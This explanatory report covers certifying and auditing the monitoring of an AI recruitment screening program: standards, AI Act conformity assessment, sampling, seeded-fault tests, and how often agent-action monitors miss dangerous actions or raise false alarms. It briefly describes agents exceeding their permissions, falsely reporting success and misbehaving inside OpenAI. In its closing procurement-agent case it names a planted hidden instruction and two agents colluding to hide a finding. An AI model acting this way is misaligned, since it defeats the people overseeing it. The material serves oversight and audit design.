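Suppose the employer applies for a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. The general rules for certifying management systems are in another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and the process takes place over a three-year cycle:

1. **Scope.** The employer decides which activities its management system covers, and the certificate lists them. An employer could include its customer-service chatbot and leave out recruitment.
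2. **Document review.** The certifier reads the employer's policies and risk assessments, and decides whether it is ready for a full audit.
3. **On-site audit.** Auditors interview staff and examine records to see whether the employer follows its own procedures. The employer must correct serious failures before it receives the certificate.
4. **Yearly surveillance.** The certifier returns at least once a year to check part of the system, including whether the employer has fixed earlier faults.
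5. **Renewal.** The certifier reviews the whole system again before the certificate expires.

Auditors usually examine a sample of records, which can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose two of the year's 52 Monday comparisons never ran. An auditor who picks ten Mondays at random has about a 35% chance of including at least one of them. Software could check all 52 in a few minutes, so the employer should ask the certifier to do that.

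### Who checks the certifier

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. According to ISO (2025), it adds to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 and is meant to ensure that certifiers are competent and rigorous. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the need for specific competence criteria to this certification market being new. For example, an auditor experienced in factory safety may not know that an impact ratio for a group of 50 applicants is unreliable.

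A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or COFRAC in France, assesses the certifier. According to ISO, it can use ISO/IEC 42006 as its criteria. The accreditation body watches the certifier carry out some of its audits but does not repeat them. Accreditation makes it more likely that the employer's auditors were competent, but it's possible that nobody at any level has tested whether the comparison detects bias.

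Certifiers can operate without accreditation, and those that have it may be accredited only for older standards, such as those on product quality. A buyer should therefore check that the certifier's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001.

### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

A provider must put its high-risk system through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. In some cases this involves a notified body, an assessor that an EU member state has designated. Article 43, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out who does the assessment:

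| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| **Biometric systems** in Annex III, such as face recognition | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| **All other Annex III systems**, including recruitment | The provider |
| **AI in regulated products**, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law, which may be a notified body |

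If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public regulator replaces the notified body. For regulated products, the AI requirements become part of the existing product assessment. The European Union clarified in its 2026 amendment that adding high-risk AI to a product does not automatically require the manufacturer to use a notified body. Manufacturers may still assess their own products where product law allows it, if they have applied standards or common specifications that also cover all the AI requirements.

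EN 18286 covers only the provider's quality management. Unless harmonised standards for the systems themselves are ready in time, providers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body. The provider of the screening program may assess its own product even though no harmonised standard covers it.

After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for meeting the requirements, and adds a CE marking. If a notified body was involved, its identification number follows the marking. If the screening program has no number, an employer can tell that no notified body has assessed it.

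This is a weak basis for a duty meant to be verifiable. The declaration is the provider's statement about its own work. The assessment also covers only the requirements for the provider's system, not the employer's duty to monitor the program in use. The first outsider to examine the weekly comparison may well be a regulator already investigating a complaint.

There is a reasonable case for self-assessment, though. Member states have been slow to set up conformity assessment. If every recruitment program needed assessment by a notified body, providers could wait months, and small ones might struggle to pay.

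Article 43 also allows the Commission to later require notified bodies for recruitment and the other self-assessed categories. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. In the meantime, the employer can require a voluntary certificate in its purchase contract. Under the Act, some certificates from EU cybersecurity schemes create a presumption that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements, but certificates that cover monitoring create no equivalent presumption.

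### When the model changes every two weeks

Suppose the provider updates the screening program every two weeks. Then 26 versions go into use between yearly visits, each scoring about 140,000 applications. A certifier who tests the current version during a visit tests the version that produced about 4% of the year's scores. A notified body's certificate can last up to four years for Annex III systems, during which the program would go through 104 versions, and up to five years for regulated products.

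One remedy is to tie each certificate to a version, so that a certificate for version 3.3 doesn't cover 3.4. This makes clear what was certified, but it is hard to keep certificates current. If the certifier needs three weeks to test a version, the provider will have replaced it before the certificate arrives. The provider could release only four versions a year, but applicants might then wait three months for it to correct a fault that lowers their scores.

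Another option is to require a new assessment after certain changes. The AI Act requires one after a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count. A provider that described its plans broadly enough might therefore retrain such a system every two weeks for years without a new assessment. The description of planned changes should include numerical limits, such as the largest permitted fall in any group's impact ratio.

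Small changes can also add up. The employer's version test blocks a release if any group's ratio falls more than 0.05 below the previous version's. If a group starts at 0.95 and each update lowers its ratio by 0.01, every update passes, but the ratio is 0.69 after a year. The weekly comparison would raise an alert only after the sixteenth update, when the ratio reached 0.79. If the employer compared each update with the certified version instead, the sixth update would exceed the limit, about 12 weeks after certification.

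With continuous automated checks, the certifier's software tests every version of the program. After each update, it could submit test applications through the program's normal interface and check that the outside witness has received the latest root of the log. If a result is missing or outside the limits, the certifier suspends the certificate. The certifier should keep the test applications secret and replace some of them regularly, because a provider that knew them could adjust the program to do well on them. Automated checks also can't determine whether the head of recruitment investigates alerts or just closes them.

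The best arrangement for the screening program is probably to combine automated checks on every version, a new assessment after specified changes, and a yearly visit to examine the alert reviews. Certifying the monitoring is easier than certifying the program, because the comparison software and the alert threshold may stay the same through all 26 updates. However, the specified changes must include those that could make the monitoring unsuitable. For example, if the program began rejecting applicants during a chat, before they submitted an application, the weekly comparison would leave them out.

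### The PIP breast implants

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how a company can pass repeated assessments while selling a fraudulent product. Around 2000, its managers began filling some breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the required medical gel. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, PIP kept its purchases of industrial gel out of its business records and falsified invoices to appear to have bought the expected amount of medical gel. PIP also chose at random which implants to fill with industrial gel, so a woman could find out which gel hers contained only by having them removed.

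EU law required a notified body to assess the breast implant maker PIP, and PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland to do it. TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP at its factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and approved it every time. PIP knew about every visit in advance, and the assessors never physically inspected an implant or audited PIP's business records. Investigators uncovered PIP's fraud in 2010, after the French regulator received information about possible problems. About 300,000 women had received the implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017).

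TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) argues that PIP gave its auditors extensive documents about the approved gel and hid all evidence of the unapproved one. The company also argues that the regulations required it to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants. French criminal courts found that TÜV Rheinland was itself a victim of the fraud.

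Elisabeth Schmitt, who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what checks a notified body such as TÜV Rheinland had to make. The court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) found no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But a notified body that has evidence that a device may break the rules must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The judgment also held that the role of notified bodies is to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients can claim compensation.

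A competent fraudster can defeat this rule by making sure the notified body has no such evidence. French courts have since expected more of the certifier. In February 2023 an appeal court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). That May, France's Supreme Court overturned all or part of several earlier appeal judgments, which had reached very different results, and sent the case to another court. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports two 2024 rulings that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, which could have revealed the defect.

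Schmitt argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud by checking delivery notes and invoices. This is doubtful, since PIP had falsified invoices. PIP would have found it harder to fake its suppliers' sales records or a laboratory test. If one implant in ten had contained industrial gel, a random sample of 30 from hospitals' stocks would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

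A certifier could make the same mistake with the screening program by relying only on evidence the employer produced, such as its written procedure, an interview with the head of recruitment and a closing entry for every alert. The certifier should also submit test applications without warning and compare the log with the provider's bill. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body that is not satisfied with a provider's tests must carry out its own. That requirement improves on what TÜV Rheinland did, but it doesn't apply to recruitment programs, which never go to a notified body.

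The EU now requires unannounced inspections of some medical device manufacturers. *Medizinprodukte*, a July 2026 statement by TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warns that a reform proposed by the Commission would largely abolish these production checks, so regulators would often discover defects only after somebody became suspicious or got hurt. The association's members earn money from inspections, so it has a financial interest in keeping them, but the PIP case supports its argument. When the European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December, TÜV-Verband again warned of fewer independent checks, and of exemptions from the AI Act.

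### What certification is good for

Certification can prevent much duplicated work. If 200 employers use the screening program and each spends three days examining the provider's logging, they spend 600 days in total. One certifier might do the job better in ten days. Small employers, which often have no analysts, would benefit most.

Certificates can also help buyers compare products. An employer choosing between two programs could see that one provider's monitoring caught 90% of test faults and the other's caught 70%. A public authority could set a minimum detection rate in its tenders. An insurer that covers discrimination claims could offer lower premiums to employers with well-tested monitoring. Because the insurer pays when monitoring fails, it also has reason to ignore certificates that don't predict fewer claims.

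These benefits depend on what the certificate contains. If it records only a pass, buyers can compare providers only by whether they have one, and providers have little reason to pay for a demanding assessment. A provider that fails could also try another certifier. The AI Act makes this harder by requiring notified bodies to tell one another when they refuse or withdraw approval of a provider's quality management system. Voluntary schemes should adopt the same rule.

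There is little evidence on whether certification improves AI monitoring. ISO/IEC 42006 is less than two years old, so no certifier has taken a company through a full three-year certification cycle under it. Comparing certified companies with others would be misleading, because careful companies are more likely to apply for certification. A better study would put the same faults into the systems of similar companies before and after some of them were certified, and count how many faults each company's monitoring reported.

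### What a monitoring certificate should contain

A useful certificate for the employer's monitoring would fit on one page:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| **Version** | Comparison software 1.4 with an alert threshold of 0.80, tested on program 3.3 with settings 118 |
| **Claims tested** | The weekly comparison covers every application received; the head of recruitment decides on every alert within two working days |
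| **Measured detection rate** | The comparison reported 36 of 40 planted faults, each of which lowered one group's impact ratio to 0.70; it raised 2 false alerts in 52 test weeks without a fault |
| **Strength of evidence** | Grade 2 out of 3: an outside witness holds hourly roots of the log |
| **Exclusions** | Groups with fewer than 500 applicants; the claim about suspending the program; whether reviewers' decisions were correct |
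| **Events that void it** | A new underlying model; a change to the comparison software or threshold; a new type of job; a deliberate deletion from the log; 12 months since issue |

The detection rate should be reported with the number and size of the faults tested. Finding 36 out of 40 is 90%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%. Size matters because a monitor that catches a fault with a ratio of 0.70 may miss one with a ratio of 0.78. False alerts matter too, because a monitor that raised an alert every week would catch every fault and still be useless. Ghanem and Al-Bander likewise want audit reports to include the rate of false findings with the detection rate wherever someone has measured the auditor's performance.

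The grade for strength of evidence comes from their scale for audits of AI agents, which works for the screening program too:

- **Grade 0:** the only evidence is the system's own account of what it did.
- **Grade 1:** the system can't alter the records, but the company that holds them can.
- **Grade 2:** an outsider can detect any change made after the company has lodged a root with a witness.
- **Grade 3:** the records come from attested software or cryptographic proofs, which also protect against entries fabricated before that point.

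If the evidence for one claim is weaker than for the others, the certificate should give a separate grade for each claim.

Some events call for suspending the certificate rather than ending it. If the witness misses one hourly root because of a network fault, the certifier can suspend the certificate until the employer explains the gap. The AI Act similarly lets a notified body suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. A copy of the certificate on the employer's website in November won't show whether the certifier withdrew it in June, so the certifier should publish the current status on a page it controls.

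## Testing whether the monitoring works

A complete log and a valid certificate do not show that the employer's monitoring would catch a fault in the screening program. An auditor can find out in five steps:

1. Follow alerts forward to see what people did about them.
2. Follow known incidents back to see whether they raised alerts.
3. Repeat a sample of past reviews.
4. Plant faults and count how many the monitoring reports.
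5. Measure how long each stage of the response took.

### Tracing alerts forward and incidents back

The auditor might start with alert A-31, which the comparison raised on Monday 16 March. According to the log, someone stopped the program at 17:05 on Tuesday, so the provider's bill should show no calls after that time. Stopping the program does not help applicants it had already marked down, so the auditor should also look for evidence that someone reconsidered their applications.

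Forward tracing can't reveal a fault that never raised an alert. To find such faults, the auditor lists incidents from sources outside the monitoring, such as applicants' complaints, the provider's fault notices and good applicants whom recruiters found among those rejected, then looks for an alert that matches each one. Suppose the list has 12 incidents and only seven have alerts. The other five are useful because somebody can find and fix the cause of each. Cloudflare discovered the gap in its certificate alerts this way.

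### Repeating past reviews

A second qualified person judges the old alerts without seeing the original decisions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) points out that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view no longer judges independently. Reading a colleague's verdict first probably has a similar effect.

Two reviewers can agree often by chance. If each closes 95% of alerts without action, they will agree about 90% of the time even if both choose at random (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). The auditor should therefore look at the alerts where at least one reviewer wanted to act, and count how often both did.

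An employer with 40 alerts a year can have all of them reviewed again. Sampling is for larger sets of records, such as the 1.83 million applications logged in six months.

### How many records to sample

Suppose the auditor checks whether each log entry gives the right job type, and a fraction *p* of entries fail. One randomly chosen entry passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the log is much larger than the sample, the chance that all *n* entries in the sample pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the chance of seeing none must be 5% or less:

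(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

If 1% of entries fail, the auditor needs to check 299 randomly chosen entries to have at least a 95% chance of finding a failure, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) is 298.07. For a small failure rate *p*, 3/*p* is a good approximation of the number of entries needed.

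| Share of entries that fail | Failures per day among 10,000 applications | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 29,956 |

An auditor who finds no failures in 299 entries can report, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of entries fail. That still allows for almost 100 failures a day. If the sample contains one failure, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. Both figures assume that the auditor recognises every failure. An auditor who spots only half of them needs 598 entries instead of 299.

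Random sampling is poor at finding rare failures, and people who tamper with records usually need to change only a few. Suppose a manager altered 20 of the 1.83 million records. A sample of 2,995 would have about a 3% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check about 255,000 records, or 14% of the log.

The auditor should also check where tampering is most likely, for example in late entries, changed settings and applications that led to complaints. Software can search the whole log for these. The auditor should report these results separately from those of the random sample, because records chosen because they look suspicious can't be used to estimate how common failures are overall.

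### Planting faults

Past incidents can't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults went unnoticed. Ghanem describes a 2025 contest, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which automated systems found 54 of 63 planted software vulnerabilities, or 86%. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. That was arguably more impressive, but it doesn't give a detection rate because the total number of real flaws is unknown.

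In a seeded test, the auditor plants known faults and counts how many the monitoring reports. For the screening program, the auditor could copy 120 weeks of test data and put a fault into 60 of them. Some faults would lower the scores of applicants from one region, and others would leave out a type of job. No real applicant would be affected, because the faults would be only in the copies. Before the test, the auditor should choose the faults and give the outside witness a hash of the list, so that neither side can change the list afterwards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should be able to set their own measures instead of validating the company's.

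Testing how staff respond requires planting a few alerts that the head of recruitment will believe are real. One senior manager should know about them and be ready to step in before anyone stops the live program.

If the monitoring reports 57 of the 60 faults, the measured detection rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 99%. There would be only about a one in 40 chance of it reporting 57 or more faults if the true rate were 86%, and about the same chance of it reporting 57 or fewer if the true rate were 99%. With 600 faults and the same measured rate, the interval would shrink to about two percentage points either side of 95%.

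The auditor's tests should include faults in which something is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they all found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions.

The test should also allow only the time and tools that the monitoring has on an ordinary day. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer checking drafts against companies' accounts caught none of the planted errors when it could look up no lines of the accounts, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Staff who know a test is under way may similarly check more than usual.

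A test result can quickly go out of date. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), researchers tuned a monitor on one language model and then used it on another. The monitor did barely better than chance at telling faulty runs from healthy ones, and raised alarms on 75% of the healthy ones. It worked well again once they retuned it. The employer should therefore repeat the seeded test whenever the provider changes the underlying model.

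### Why the false-alarm rate matters

The 60 test weeks without a fault are there to expose a monitor that detects every fault simply by raising an alert every week.

*StepShield* (2026) shows that a detection rate alone can mislead. It tested monitors on runs of AI agents, including some in which the agent went beyond what it was allowed to do. One monitor caught 86% of these bad runs but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. If 81 runs in every 1,000 are bad, as in the test set, that monitor raises about 70 correct alerts and 717 false ones, so 91% of its alerts are false. A better monitor caught 95.4% of the bad runs and flagged only 5.6% of the harmless ones, which gives about 77 correct alerts and 51 false ones.

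The rarer faults are, the larger the share of alerts that are false. Suppose the screening program develops two faults a year, and the weekly comparison catches 95% of them but raises a false alert in 2 of every 52 weeks without a fault. About half of its alerts will be false, even though both rates look good.

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more faults. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that blocks dangerous actions by the company's coding agent. Its fast first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. Adding a slower second check cut that to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions the monitor missed from 6.6% to 17%.

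The auditor can also check real alerts to estimate how many are false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used both methods on an AI tool that looks for mistakes in research papers. The tool found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. People checked 316 mistakes it reported in real papers and confirmed 263 (83%).

### Timing the response

The auditor should time each stage separately, because the total can hide where the delay arose. Alert A-31 gives these times:

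| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Comparison to opening of the review | 28 hours 35 minutes |
| Opening to decision | 6 hours 15 minutes |
| Decision to stopping the program | 35 minutes |

The employer completed the review within its limit of two working days and stopped the program within its limit of four hours. But the program ran for more than 35 hours after the comparison and scored nearly 15,000 more applications, mostly while the alert was unopened. A shorter deadline for opening alerts would help more than a faster way to switch the program off.

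Delays can also occur after a person starts reviewing an alert. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of an agent that misbehaved inside the company. The monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

### Why planted faults may be easier to find than real ones

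Testers can only plant faults they think of, and they tend to plant ones that nobody could dispute. Real faults are often smaller and more ambiguous. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

Tests of Anthropic's monitor show how much the choice of faults matters:

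| Faults in the test | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated data theft (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Simulated attacks by the research company Apollo Research, after improvements (Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)) | Not stated | 7% |
| Dangerous commands from a study of human reviewers (the same article) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real dangerous actions by agents (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% |
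| Actions after deliberately ambiguous requests (*Measuring the Permission Gate*) | 142 | 81% |

Anthropic changed the monitor between some of these tests, so the faults do not explain all the variation. Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number", but that row is based on only 52 real actions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

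Ghanem proposes testing a checker by dividing its miss rate on a system's own faults by its miss rate on independently planted faults. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the checker and the system share blind spots. Anthropic's miss rates of 17% and 5.7% give a ratio of about 3, but the two sets contain different kinds of action, which may explain part of the gap.

The ambiguous requests come from an independent test. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the monitor also blocked 19.8% of the harmless actions in that test. Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the monitor's main check, which missed 70% of the dangerous actions that reached it. The cases were deliberately hard, so the 81% figure, like the 5.7% figure, isn't typical of everyday use.

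Apollo Research's test is a good model for auditors. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, Anthropic used them to improve the monitor, and Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved monitor caught about half of the unseen attacks that it had previously missed. Anthropic could not have achieved that just by blocking the attacks it had been shown.

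A detection rate also applies only to the activity a monitor examines. Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) found that part of OpenAI's internal agent activity was unmonitored. OpenAI has since extended its coverage, as it explains in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

### How well people and software detect faults

In the largest recent comparison of human and automated review, software did far better than people. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one of the permission requests each tester saw with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automated monitor blocked 937 (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

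Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. But the company's data on ordinary use also suggests that frequent requests wear people down. Users approve 97% of requests to run single commands but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most single commands are safe, which explains some of the difference. The head of recruitment, who sees a few alerts a month, is probably in a better position to review carefully than a recruiter who skims thousands of rejected applications.

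People can also spot an error without acting on it. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors overall and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, but they rarely changed their own ratings as a result.

Monitoring software can miss failures and raise false alarms. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways of finding runs in which an AI agent reported success after failing. With each method limited to flagging 10% of runs, a small statistical model found 72% of these false successes, while the best language model acting as a judge found 13%. Half of the statistical model's flags were false alarms. Each method caught some failures that the other missed, so an employer may do better by combining them than by using only the higher-scoring one.

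### Signs of monitoring in form only

Some employers' monitoring will produce all the required records but catch nothing. Each of the following signs can have an innocent explanation, so the auditor should treat it as a reason to look further.

**Reviews are implausibly fast.** Suppose the head of recruitment closed eight alerts between 16:52 and 16:54 on a Friday, and each alert linked to dozens of applications. The alerts might have been duplicates of one that somebody had already investigated. Log entries showing which applications the head of recruitment opened should help settle this. If they close planted alerts just as quickly, duplication is a much less plausible explanation.

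**Reviewers never disagree with the program.** Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides an error-prone machine is not really reviewing it. Suppose one in ten of the program's recommendations is wrong and a reasonably careful recruiter notices half of the errors. That recruiter would disagree with 5% of recommendations and have about a 0.6% chance of agreeing with 100 in a row. To do this calculation, the auditor needs the program's error rate, which can be estimated from recruiters' blind readings of a random sample.

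**Settings change shortly before an audit.** Suppose the employer used an alert threshold of 0.70 for eleven months and raised it to 0.80 two weeks before the auditor arrived. The current settings would look fine, so the auditor should apply the 0.80 threshold to all 52 weekly results. If that gives nine alerts and the log contains two, the employer missed seven. A scheduled update could explain the timing of the change, but not the missing alerts. An employer could also lower the threshold again after the audit, so the auditor should check the settings without warning a few weeks later.

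## Choosing and supervising the auditor

Every test of the employer's monitoring depends on the auditor who runs it, who can miss a failure or leave it out of the report. To find and report failures reliably, the auditor needs access to the right records, the competence to understand them, pay that doesn't depend on pleasing the client, and tools that don't share the faults of the system under audit.

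### What an auditor needs

If the employer shows the auditor only the alerts that the head of recruitment has closed, the auditor can judge those reviews but can't discover a week in which the comparison never ran. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, staff, and records of governance and computing use, in proportion to what the audit covers. They found that most outside assessments still rely on public information. Developers that grant more access usually do so under one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and these developers can influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessor publishes.

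Few people have the skills to check a log for tampering, judge a recruiter's decision and question a language model's developer, all three of which the audit may require. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms use subcontractors or form consortia to cover the skills they need. The employer should also ask who will do the work, because a firm's reputation doesn't show that the staff it sends understand selection rates.

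An auditor who finds a fault also needs to be willing to report it. If the employer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year, the auditor has a reason to soften bad news.

The auditor's tools matter because auditors increasingly use AI. Suppose the auditor has an AI agent read rejected applications and decide whether the rejections were reasonable. If the agent and the screening program use the same language model, and that model undervalues foreign degrees, the agent will probably approve the program's mistakes. A simple program that recalculates the impact ratios would not share this fault.

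### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit's conclusions depend on the company's word:

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor can conclude | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Examines a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | Whether that system has the properties the company claims, if the company's information is sound | Baseline for frontier AI now |
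| **AAL-2** | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Whether the company's wider practices support its claims, with fewer assumptions | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| **AAL-3** | Examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, and takes still less for granted | Whether the company as a whole manages its risks as it claims | Not yet feasible |
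| **AAL-4** | Verifies the company's claims continuously, using methods that withstand deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

The levels are for frontier developers, but they also help in planning an audit of the screening program. At level 1, the auditor might spend two weeks testing program 3.3 on files that the employer supplies. At level 2, the auditor would also read the original logs, compare them with the provider's bill, and ask the analytics team whether anyone had pressed them to ignore an alert.

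Level 1 matches the best current practice, so some auditors can already provide it. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon because tests of a single product miss much of the risk. A company can cause harm with a model it uses only internally, or fail to protect a model from theft. For example, part of OpenAI's internal agent activity went unmonitored, and an audit of ChatGPT alone would not have revealed that.

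Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 out of reach for both technical and organisational reasons. The technical difficulty is clearest at level 4, where the auditor would need reliable evidence of everything the company runs. Otherwise, a company that wanted to deceive its auditor could hand over genuine records from most of its computers and leave out the rest. Even cryptographic proofs cover only the computations that a company discloses. Continuous verification would also require many more auditors, with year-round access to the company. The paper calls for research and pilot projects to prepare for these levels.

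Several people who co-wrote the paper work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain work from its recommendations. But the paper acknowledges that costs rise with each level and does not recommend the highest level for everyone.

### Grading the auditor's independence

The assurance levels describe the whole audit, while Ghanem and Al-Bander focus on the auditor's independence. Professional codes usually treat independence as a yes-or-no question about money and personal ties, and Ghanem and Al-Bander note that New York's hiring law also defines an independent auditor only in these terms. An auditor could meet that definition while using the audited company's own AI model to check logs that the company can edit.

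Their scheme grades an audit on three scales, the last of which is the evidence scale used in the monitoring certificate:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Which AI components the two sides share | How well the evidence resists tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | The system or its operators review their own work | The same model, instructions, guardrails, tools and hosting | The system's own account is the only evidence |
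| **1** | Another team under the same management does the audit | A different version of the model, but the same tools, guardrails or hosting | The company holds the logs and could alter them |
| **2** | The audited company hires and pays a separate organisation | At most a cloud service; the model family, supplier and tools differ | An outsider can detect later changes |
| **3** | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access | No AI components; the auditor also has a separate route to the data | Attested software or cryptographic proofs produce the records |

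The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because anyone seeking an undeserved pass can exploit the weakest point. A strong mandate therefore can't make up for poor evidence. If a regulator appointed an auditor who used the company's own model and relied on the system's account of itself, the audit would get a 3 for control but 0 overall. If either side refuses to disclose its AI components, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1. AI may gather evidence at any grade, but a named person with the authority to withhold the audit opinion must sign it.

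Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest a minimum of 2 on each scale for high-risk systems. They say a conventional audit is enough for a program that scores applications but leaves the decision to a human. The screening program is harder to classify because most applicants it leaves off the shortlist are rejected without a recruiter reconsidering them. Their scheme is useful for the screening program mainly if the auditor also uses AI.

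### Why a second AI reviewer may add little

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same fault 1% of the time. More generally, when each reviewer misses a share *p* of faults, the probability that both miss a particular one is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

*ρ* is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *p* at 10%, a correlation of 0.5 raises the probability that both miss a problem from 1% to 5.5%. At a correlation of 1 it is 10%, so the second reviewer adds nothing.

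Hiring more reviewers doesn't solve this. If every pair of reviewers has the same correlation *ρ*, *n* reviewers are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, nine reviewers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never brings that figure above two.

Buying from different suppliers provides only limited independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which found that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes, corresponding to a correlation of about 0.44. Kohli's judges rated text instead of carrying out audits, so the figure for auditors could be quite different.

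### The procurement-agent case

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their scheme to an imaginary AI agent that matches purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts, and reports any discrepancies. They consider four faults:

- **Hidden instruction:** text in a supplier's note tricks the agent into suppressing a report.
- **Duplicate invoice:** a second invoice arrives with altered payment details.
- **Rewritten log:** a member of staff later changes the record of discrepancies.
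- **Secret coordination:** the procurement agent and an auditing agent cooperate to hide a finding.

The procurement agent misses some faults. The table shows the share of these that each kind of audit would find and report, according to the paper's model. The three grades are for control, shared components and evidence, in that order.

| Audit | Grades | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
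|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports on itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different components, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different components, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |
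| Regulator's auditor, different components, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the values behind these figures rather than measuring them, and they warn against quoting the figures as expected detection rates for any real system.

The internal team's 5.9% is the share of the procurement agent's missed faults that the team reports. Suppose the procurement agent misses 100 of 1,000 faults. The team's auditing agent belongs to the same model family, so the authors assume that it misses 90 of those 100 for the same reason. It catches an average of 9.9 of the other ten. The authors also assume that an internal team reports only 60% of what its agent catches, or about 5.9 faults.

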